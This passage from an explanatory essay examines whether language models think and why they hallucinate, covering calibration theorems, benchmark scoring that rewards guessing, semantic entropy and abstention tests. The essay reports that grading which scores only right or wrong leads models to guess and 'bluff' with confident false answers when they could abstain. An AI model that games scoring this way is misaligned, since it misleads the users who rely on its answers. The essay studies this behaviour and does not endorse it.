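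Shanahan draws a broader requirement from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that language makes sense only as part of activities people share. Shanahan imagines Alice asking both her friend Bob and a simple chatbot named BOT which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi". Bob knows that Alice is asking and what she wants to find out. If she doubts him, he can look at a map, ask someone or argue the point. BOT can do none of this. Shanahan concludes that BOT does not really know the answer, although Alice does no harm by casually saying that it does.

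He considers it a category mistake to say that the model alone believes something, because knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word differs from knowing where Burundi is. Saying that a whole chatbot believes something makes sense, but he thinks it is false of one as simple as BOT. He explicitly leaves open whether such words could apply to other systems built on language models.

The distinction between the two kinds of knowledge is sound, but it doesn't show that a network knows only which word comes next, since learning that might involve learning something about countries. Shanahan goes further, writing that the model's internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. It is hard to see how he could know this without examining them. His point about BOT is stronger, but it applies less clearly to a product that can search for a map and correct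 its answer.

### Giving the verb to the character

In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described a chatbot as playing a role. They apply mental words to the character rather than the network, as someone does when saying that Hamlet suspects his uncle. Marks and colleagues later did the same in their account of "the Assistant".

They add that a model does not have to settle on one version of its character. In a game of twenty questions, a person chooses an object at the start and keeps it in mind. A chatbot may answer every question and then name a teapot as its object, but if the user regenerates that last reply, it may name a different object that fits the same answers. It would then be wrong to say that the character had been thinking of a teapot all along.

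This helps describe false output. Shanahan and colleagues consider a model whose training ended in 2021 and which says that France are the football world champions. France won in 2018 and Argentina in 2022, so the answer was out of date by 2023, but a well-informed character speaking in 2021 would have given it. Regenerating the reply would probably produce France again, whereas regenerating the answer about Ellingsen's birthday would produce various dates. Describing the character as sincerely mistaken helps predict the first case but not the second.

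*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless and that users treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. People can still learn facts this way, much as they can learn where an Italian town is by hearing that it is on the heel of the boot. This proposal is related to Shanahan's but more radical, since his is about which subject a mental verb should have and does not require the outputs to be meaningless.

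Role play explains the character's apparent moods and opinions better than it explains successful reasoning. A novelist can write that a detective multiplied 347 by 28 in his head without doing the multiplication. But to print the correct answer, the novelist has to work it out, look it up or ask someone. If a chatbot's character gives the answer 9,716, something in the system had to produce that number. Saying that the character thinks doesn't settle whether the process that produced the number is also thinking.

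### What each theory would need to find

The theories call for different evidence, and some findings that would satisfy one would be irrelevant to another.

| Theory | What would support "it thinks" | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Ascribing beliefs and aims predicts replies well across many situations and wordings | Trivial changes in wording keep reversing the apparent beliefs |
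| Belief-like representations (Chalmers; Herrmann and Levinstein) | Internal states that meet the conditions for belief, with steps leading from some to others | Researchers can decode the states, but the network does not use them |
| Inference by general rules (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Steps that follow logical form and work the same way for any subject | A separate learned link for each familiar case |
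| Thinking by association (Gottlieb and colleagues) | Representations of the world that activate one another | No representations of anything beyond text |
| Consciousness | Signs of experience that do not depend on the model's own reports | The system lacks something that consciousness requires |
| Shared form of life (Shanahan) | The system can check its claims against the world and other people, and revise them | It can only continue text |
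| Role play (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds) | A character stable enough for "thinks" to describe it usefully | The character's apparent thoughts change whenever the user regenerates a reply |

Measurements and experiments, not conceptual argument, are needed to establish whether a network calculates 9,716 or has stored it, whether its internal states represent a sentence and its denial consistently, and whether its written reasoning affects its answer. A complete account of how the network multiplies could settle whether the network thinks for someone who holds that thinking requires general rules of inference, but it would not change the mind of someone who holds that only conscious beings think.

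## Mathematical results: when prediction must produce false statements

The invented model in the birthday example gave 95% of its probability to dates when a user asked about Mara Ellingsen, whose birthday did not appear in its training text. A good predictor of text should do much the same, because documents that mention somebody's birthday usually give a date, and very few say that the writer doesn't know it. Several theorems turn this observation into minimum rates of false output, using only the probabilities that a model gives to texts.

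### Calibration and facts without a pattern

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of its reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but a program that made up whole sentences of this kind would nearly always be wrong, because very few combinations of person, food, place and day are true and no rule determines which. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from a rule that a model can learn, so the argument does not apply to them.

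The theorem is about calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that probability in ordinary text. This is a weak requirement, since even a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day meets it.

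Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in new documents are about people whose birthdays never appeared in training. A calibrated model must then give about a fifth of its probability for birthday statements to ones that were not in its training data. The training data doesn't show which of these are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that fifth goes to false statements.

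To estimate this unseen share, Kalai and Vempala use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of training statements whose fact occurs exactly once. For example, ten training documents might each give one birthday, with five giving Einstein's, three giving Marie Curie's, and two giving those of different botanists. If we hide each document in turn and look for its birthday in the other nine, only the botanists' birthdays are missing, so the estimate is two in ten, or 20%.

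With a probability of at least 99%, the theorem gives:

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. If half of all posts about people's lunches report something found nowhere else, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunch posts it generates. The bound is much less useful for birthdays, because there are only 364 falsehoods for each fact and the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points. For that term to be small, falsehoods must outnumber facts by many thousands to one, as they do with lunches.

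Kalai and Vempala also assume that the training text contains no errors, that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and that the world does not change. Real text is messier, which usually means more errors, although they allow that some departures from these assumptions might lower the minimum. The assumption most open to doubt is regularity, roughly that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than another. It fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, because their usual lunch is a much more likely answer than any other. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one part of this assumption, the bound no longer implies a minimum above zero once the training text is large enough.

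*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing the amount of novelty in the training text changed the hallucination rate as the theorem predicts. But the theorem does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of false output. Published articles are usually listed in many places, such as CVs, indexes and other articles' reference lists, so few should occur only once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a network has to store a great deal besides titles. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops a related idea, deriving hallucination from the best use of limited memory.

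### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to errors of every kind, and to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". They compare generating text with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid, where a classifier must label each text it receives as valid or as an error. Half of the texts are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random.

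Any language model can be used as such a classifier. The classifier labels a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. The threshold for Ellingsen's birthday is 1/364, or about 0.27%. The model gave the false date, March 14, a probability of 0.7% and the true date, October 9, a probability of 0.3%. Both are above the threshold, so the classifier labels both "valid".

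Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where:

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error;
- err_iiv is the share of the mixture that the classifier labels wrongly;
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors among all plausible texts;
- δ is a measure of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up.

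*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, includes a short proof. When an error lies above the threshold, the classifier mislabels it. This adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because errors make up half the mixture and are all equally likely. The model generates the same error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which adds at least twice as much to err.

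The classifier also wrongly labels valid texts below the threshold as errors. If these texts make up 10% of the training distribution, they add 5% to err_iiv. A calibrated model must also give about 10% of its probability to texts below the threshold. The valid ones can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of the 10% goes to errors, and is again about twice the 5% from the classifier's mistakes.

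Pre-training tends to make δ small. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 60% of the training distribution but the model assigns them a total probability of 70%. Scaling their probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, so a training procedure that keeps lowering the loss should close the gap.

The bound also covers errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. Older "trigram" models predicted each word from the previous two, so a model choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" could use only the words "out of". If the same sentence about a man is equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues explain a modern mistake in a similar way. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters.

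### The singleton rate

For arbitrary facts, the bound depends on how often each fact occurs in training. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once, not counting replies of "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the total number of training examples. In the birthday example, two of the four people are singletons, but sr is 2/10 because N counts all ten documents, including repeats.

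With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on N examples then satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term is only 0.5%, far less than the 82 points in the earlier theorem.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in pre-training, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is a good approximation when N, the number of training examples, is very large. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is 18%. With one million examples, it is under 8%, because the third term is nearly 12%.

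A better proof could not raise this minimum by much. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a simple program that memorises every answer in the training data. When asked about a person whose answer is not in that data, it abstains as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. This program is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate.

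Adding plenty of "I don't know" replies to the training text would not solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for such replies and the errors remain. A calibrated model abstains on a question as often as writers do, and a writer who has Ellingsen's birth certificate has no reason to abstain just because the model has never seen it.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

These results are about pretrained models. Developers then train models further, partly to reduce false output, so the results alone don't explain why it persists. Kalai and colleagues blame the way most tests score answers.

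Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right expects to score

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

if it answers, and 0 if it abstains. Answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a date picked at random, with one chance in 365, beats an honest admission of ignorance. More generally, Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers.

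Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. Abstaining still scores 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, and so p > t. To get the highest expected score, a model should therefore answer only if its confidence is above t.

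If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a confidence of 0.6 would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this case as 2, which would move the break-even point to two-thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct figure.) Here are the expected scores for a few levels of confidence:

| Confidence in the answer | Answer, right-or-wrong grading | Answer, wrong answers cost 3 | Abstain, either way |
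|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% ("March 14" for Ellingsen) | 0.007 | −2.97 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 97% ("March 14" for Einstein) | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0 |

An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. A model can then guess freely when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large. They concede that users seldom state a confidence threshold, so a model that does well on such tests may still misjudge how cautious to be with an ordinary question.

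"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also examines ten influential tests and finds that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong. In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fairly helpful reply that contains false statements. On another test, SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the company's GPT-5-mini but also gave far more wrong answers.

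The derivation shows which behaviour earns higher scores, but it can't show how strongly scores influence developers. Companies publish these results and use them to compare models, so the explanation is plausible. Researchers would have to measure how much false output would disappear if the tests changed.

### Whether false output is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a conclusion that sounds much stronger. It treats a model as a computable function, one that a program could compute, and the truth as another, which gives the one correct output for each input. By the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from the truth on at least one input.

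Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. List all the models and all the questions, then choose a correct answer to each question that differs from what the corresponding model gives. Here is the idea with three invented models, where the correct answer is always one more than the figure in bold:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
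|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | **9** | 2 |
| Model C | 5 | 9 | **2** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 10 | 3 |

Model A is wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. The same method works for an infinite list of models, and a variation makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof defines the truth after listing the models, so it shows that for every model there is some possible truth that the model gets wrong, not that every model gets the actual world wrong. By this definition, a pocket calculator hallucinates relative to a world in which 3 + 8 is 12, but nobody would consider that a defect in the calculator. Xu and colleagues extend their conclusion to real models on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one, which overlooks the difference between a possible truth and the actual one.

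The paper also gives more realistic examples, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. This takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so a model whose running time grows more slowly cannot complete the list for large n. That is a real limit, though few people would call an incomplete list a hallucination.

Infinitely many errors can also be rare in practice if the questions that cause them hardly ever come up. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue this in a paper whose title states that hallucinations are inevitable but "can be made statistically negligible".

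Xu and colleagues disagree with Kalai and colleagues mostly about abstention. Xu and colleagues' formal definition allows each question one correct output and counts anything else, including "I don't know", as a hallucination. Yet later in the paper they write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they limit their claim to models that eventually answer something outside their training data. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid from the start. They describe a system that answers what it can from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, and it can answer sums that nobody has written down before.

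This system is consistent with their theorem because it is badly calibrated. It outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text. The theorem implies errors only for models that match the text closely, and post-training can make that match less close. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before post-training and worse calibration afterwards. Kalai and Vempala had already warned in 2023 against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable, although their title suggests that it is.

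A database with a calculator could avoid every error, but it couldn't write a biography. Kalai and colleagues cite theorems showing that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to cover the full range of valid text. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi and Wei (2026) study generators that may keep making errors forever, but only at a limited rate. They prove that for some very large collections of languages, the permitted error rate determines whether generation is possible at all.

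### Guessing without a malfunction

A pretrained model that gives Ellingsen a false birthday is doing what its training rewarded, and so is a post-trained model that answers because its developers selected for high scores on right-or-wrong tests. The *Nature* article therefore describes hallucination as an unintended result of objectives and incentives, "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". OpenAI has employed three of the article's four authors and has an obvious interest in that description, but the proofs do not depend on that description.

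The theorems count against the word "hallucination" if it is supposed to name a disorder. A doctor treating hallucinations looks for something that has gone wrong, but the theorems imply that a predictor will produce false dates even when it works perfectly. A false date is still a failure of the product, because the person who asked for a birthday wanted the right one.

"Guess" describes these cases better. Someone who guesses lacks the information, picks from the plausible answers and is occasionally right, so the word covers a lucky "October 9" as well as "March 14". It also doesn't suggest illness. It doesn't describe other errors well, such as a popular misconception that a model repeats with high probability because it is common in the training text. People who guess also usually know that they are guessing, and "bluff", which Kalai and colleagues sometimes use instead, adds a wish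 to seem knowledgeable. The mathematics doesn't establish that a model knows it is guessing or wishes to seem knowledgeable.

The theorems also cannot establish what a network represents, because the only facts about the model that enter them are the probabilities of its outputs. The program that memorises answers and picks other dates at random is little more than a list, yet it has nearly the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can have. Kalai and Vempala remark that an ideal, superintelligent model would also hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy, and it could print false birthdays as often as the list does. They also consider their theorem compatible with studies suggesting that models "know" when they are making something up. The scoring rule likewise takes a test-taker's confidence as given, and experiments are needed to find out whether a language model has anything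 that works like confidence.

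## Tests of behaviour: whether models separate what they know from what they guess

Researchers use several tests to see whether a language model separates what it knows from what it guesses. They compare the model's confidence with how often it is right (calibration), check whether its answer stays the same when the question is reworded (consistency), and see whether it declines to answer questions it would have got wrong (abstention).

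These tests bear on the charge that language models are indifferent to truth. Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of Albert Einstein and Mara Ellingsen, an invented botanist whose birthday was not in its training text. If nothing in the model distinguished the two birthdays, it would answer about Ellingsen as readily, confidently and consistently as about Einstein. If its behaviour differs, something in the system separates them, although a test from outside can't show what.

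### Asking a model whether it is right

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models from Anthropic with up to 52 billion weights. The largest was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. For example, options it gave a 70% probability of being correct were right about 70% of the time. But this only required ranking the options against each other. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and the model chose the new option too rarely.

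Kadavath and colleagues then had models judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question and answer in a new prompt, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually near 50% and therefore uninformative. With 20 worked examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers first also helped, presumably because five different birthdays for the same person suggest that none is reliable. The researchers point out that a model has no explicit way of telling whether it wrote the answer it is judging, so the task is closer to marking an exam paper than to introspection.

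In a harder test, the model predicts how likely it is to be right before it answers. The researchers drew 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model, through an extra output, to predict what share would be right. Given one new trivia question that the model usually got right and one that it usually got wrong, this output scored the first higher about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After training on trivia alone, the figure was 93% for arithmetic but only 61% for completing stories. The predicted probabilities were also often far off on these new tasks.

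Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the output may reflect how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what this model knows. An obscure botanist's birthday, for example, is hard for nearly everybody. To check, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Part of the signal therefore seems to concern the particular model, but the effect was small, and general difficulty could account for much of the signal.

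### Counting meanings instead of wordings

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, the spread was itself a sign of guessing. Measuring spread is harder when answers are full sentences, because a model can say the same thing in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure that ignores wording. Their program samples ten answers to a question and sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question, and a language model makes that judgement. The program then computes

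SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. In the simpler version of the method, P(c) is just the group's share of the samples. Here are ten invented replies to the question of where Ellingsen was born:

| Meaning | Replies | Share | −P ln P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | "Bergen" (3), "She was born in Bergen" (2) | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Oslo | "Oslo" (2), "It was Oslo" (1) | 0.3 | 0.36 |
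| Tromsø | "In Tromsø" (2) | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 1.03. Suppose the model is asked where Einstein was born and replies "Ulm" five times, "He was born in Ulm" three times and "Einstein's birthplace was Ulm" twice. If each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would also be 1.03. Because all ten replies mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0.

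Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, semantic entropy ranked a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy based on wording and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. The grouping can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one reply and "1 October 1998" in others, the program put the replies in separate groups and treated the model as unsure.

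The method detects only the errors that Farquhar and colleagues call "confabulations", which are arbitrary wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The method can't detect a misconception that a model repeats every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero.

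Farquhar and colleagues take their results to suggest that models are better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued. That seems to give the models too much credit, because a separate program sampled the replies, grouped them and computed the score while the model kept answering. The result does count against the claim that the system produces right and wrong answers in the same way, since the wrong ones tend to vary more across samples.

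### Sorting errors by asking again

Kim and colleagues want to restrict "hallucination" to confident errors. They audited 91 papers and found that only 35% define it that way. Another 40% count any factual error, 21% count text that is unfaithful to a source, and 4% count text that contradicts itself. They also surveyed 24 first authors on hallucination papers. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so.

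Nineteen of the 24 thought it important to know whether a model lacks a piece of knowledge or has it and misapplies it. The audited papers seldom check this. According to the audit's table, 48 of them conclude that fixing errors requires new knowledge, at least in part, but only seven of these report whether the errors persist after rephrasing.

Kim and colleagues therefore propose a test:

1. Ask the original question. If the answer is right, there is no hallucination.
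2. If it is wrong, ask again using paraphrases that add no hints, with several instructions and sampling settings.
3. If any reply is right, call the error a semantic illusion.
4. If no reply is right but at least one admits uncertainty, call it expressed uncertainty.
5. If every reply is wrong and none admits uncertainty, call it a confabulation.

Semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, but expressed uncertainty does not. The table shows a short version of the test applied to three hypothetical models.

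| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| "Which city is Australia's capital?" | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
| "Name the capital city of Australia." | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| The original question, with an invitation to say "I don't know" | Sydney | Sydney | I don't know |
| Label | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

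A paraphrase such as "Which city, built as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, is Australia's capital?" would break the rules because it contains a hint. To check for hints, the researchers measured how much each paraphrase changed the probability a model assigned to the right answer. The typical change was close to zero.

Model C's error isn't a hallucination under this scheme, because the model produced an admission of ignorance elsewhere in the test. But a user who typed the original question would still read "Sydney" with no warning. This affects how to read one of the main results. Without the invitation to say "I don't know", 36% of errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. With it, the figures were 4% and 32%. So for most questions that the tested models persistently got wrong, they could produce an admission of ignorance when a prompt invited one, but people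 who ask without that invitation still get the false answer.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from research on the trick question about Moses and the Ark. The comparison fits the idea of having a fact and failing to use it, but it fits the test less well, because replacing "Moses" with "Noah" corrects a mistake in the question, so the result isn't an equivalent paraphrase.

"Confabulation" causes more trouble. Yarin Gal is an author of both this paper and the one on semantic entropy, but the two papers use the word for different patterns of error:

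| Pattern of replies | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, with a different answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always wrong, with the same answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sometimes right and sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the older use, describing confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to answers that are arbitrary or conflict between samples. A claim that a technique "detects confabulations" therefore needs a definition of the term, as do claims about hallucination.

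### What the labels predict

Kim and colleagues applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations to two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

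Errors that persist when a question is rephrased are also hard to fix. Kim and colleagues argue that this finding isn't circular, because the 14 methods were given only the original question and the gap also appears for methods that don't use rephrasing. The labels are therefore useful to an engineer, who can test about ten paraphrases to learn whether a model probably needs a database or just a better prompt.

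The detection results are less encouraging. Detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest average scores to questions labelled as expressed uncertainty, which are not hallucinations under the new definition. They missed about half of the confabulations that remained after models were invited to say "I don't know", though results varied widely between methods. Asking models for a confidence score didn't help much either, because they tended to report high confidence in wrong answers. The uncertainty signals that best detected confabulations came from a network's internal activity.

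The labels depend on how many paraphrases of a question the researchers try. An extra paraphrase can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the researchers treat their count of confabulations as an upper limit on what a model can't be made to produce. They found that labels changed little after about ten paraphrases.

More attempts also make a lucky right answer more likely. The full test produces 600 replies, from 30 paraphrases, four instructions and five sampling settings. In the invented example, the model gave Ellingsen's real birthday a probability of 0.3%. If each reply were an independent draw at that rate, the right date would appear at least once in about 84% of such tests, and the error would count as a semantic illusion even though the date had come up by chance. With ten draws, the right date would appear in only 3% of tests. Real replies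 aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they are a good reason to prefer the short version of the test and to require more than one right answer.

### Right one time in six

For questions labelled as semantic illusions, Gemma gave the right answer on a median of 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on a median of 13%. This is far more often than someone guessing birthdays would be right, but about as often as someone guessing among six to eight plausible answers.

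A model that answers "Canberra" for one phrasing in six arguably knows the capital of Australia, if luck isn't the explanation. Nobody supplied the answer between attempts, so it must have come from the model's weights. Kim and colleagues call such knowledge "accessible", but admit that they use "knowledge" loosely and that nobody can verify from outside whether a model really has it.

The case against saying that the model "knows" Australia's capital is that this would mislead users, who would get a wrong answer five times out of six. The description also does badly by Dennett's standard, because attributing to the model the belief that Canberra is the capital would predict its replies poorly. Attributing the belief that Sydney is the capital would predict them better, but would fail whenever the model said "Canberra".

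People also fail to produce things they know. Someone who can't think of an actor's name usually recognises it when a friend suggests it, and we count that as knowing. Kadavath and colleagues gave models a similar test, showing them proposed answers and asking whether each was true. If a model reliably accepted "Canberra" and rejected "Sydney", it would be fair to say that it knew Australia's capital but often failed to retrieve it. If its verdicts changed with the phrasing as much as its answers did, "knows" would be misleading, and it would be better to report how often the model was right.

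### Errors about facts in plain view

A birthday question tests what a model retained from training, but other false outputs concern things written in the prompt. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as a mismatch with a reference world and applies this definition in settings where a computer program keeps track of every fact. The settings are simple maps with rooms and objects, chess positions, and records of commands typed into a computer terminal. The table shows the error rates of two leading models from the first half of 2026, both using written reasoning.

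| What the question requires | GPT-5.5, maps | Claude Opus 4.6, maps | GPT-5.5, terminal | Claude Opus 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading off a visible fact | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Remembering earlier states | 5.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Working out causes and effects | 25.3% | 25.2% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Recognising that the evidence is insufficient | 0.1% | 3.4% | 23.1% | 39.4% |

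Liu and colleagues describe errors about directly visible facts as nearly solved for frontier models. That is true of GPT-5.5 in all three settings, but it overstates the performance of Claude Opus 4.6, which got 22.7% of the corresponding chess questions wrong. Some of those questions, such as whether a piece is defended, do take a little working out.

Models still had difficulty predicting what would happen next on a map, for instance which tiles a flood would leave passable. They also relied too much on written signs in the maps. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning made more errors when a notice board correctly stated the rules (42.0%) than when there was no board (28.4%).

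Under the reference-world definition, a wrong forecast about a flood is a hallucination, though most people would probably call it a miscalculation. Giving a definite answer when the evidence is insufficient is closer to the everyday meaning of the word, because the model states something that nothing in its input supports. GPT-5.5 almost never did this on the maps, but with terminal records of up to 60,000 characters, it gave a definite answer to nearly a quarter of the questions that had none. A model that correctly declines to answer in one setting may still make things up in another.

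Comparisons between models in these tests need some care. Liu and colleagues allowed models with written reasoning 16,000 tokens for that reasoning, while other models had 256 tokens for their whole answer. GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions and also rated whether they were answerable.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, runs a test that, unlike most, penalises wrong guesses. The score is the percentage of answers that are right minus the percentage that are wrong, and declining to answer loses no points. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right.

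In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how Carbon and Fable divided their answers:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
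| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

(Carbon's first three figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) Fable gave more right answers, but when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, while Carbon usually declined. For a user who can't check the replies, Carbon's behaviour separates knowing from guessing much better.

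A low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the October ranking, 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, since its net score was not among the top three. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion weights, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the original version of the test.

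Net scores on *AA-Omniscience* have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis introduced the test in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The best net score in the original paper was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By April 2026 the best score was 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy that month, 57%, but its net score was only 20, which means it got about 37% of the questions wrong. GPT-6 Astra led in September with 44. The October version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. The rise from 44 in September to 54 on the October version therefore understates the improvement.

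On this test, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Fable's 22% could mean that it often gave wrong answers it was more than 50% confident in, or that it tended to answer no matter how unsure it was. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by recording the model's confidence in each answer, as Kadavath and colleagues did.

### What replies leave open

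These tests count against the strongest form of the claim that models are indifferent to truth. Confidence, consistency and abstention all vary with whether a model is right, although imperfectly and with large differences between models. Hicks and colleagues could respond that indifference is an attitude, and that a system can sort reliable answers from unreliable ones without caring whether they are true. A model's answers alone could not settle whether it cares.

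Consistency can also come from the software around the network. If the sampling routine always picks the most probable token, the semantic entropy will be zero for Ellingsen's birthday as well as for Einstein's, though the model's probabilities for the two dates differ as much as before. Rephrasing the question may reveal the difference, but a user who sees only the same answer each time can't tell whether the consistency comes from the model's training or from the sampling setting.

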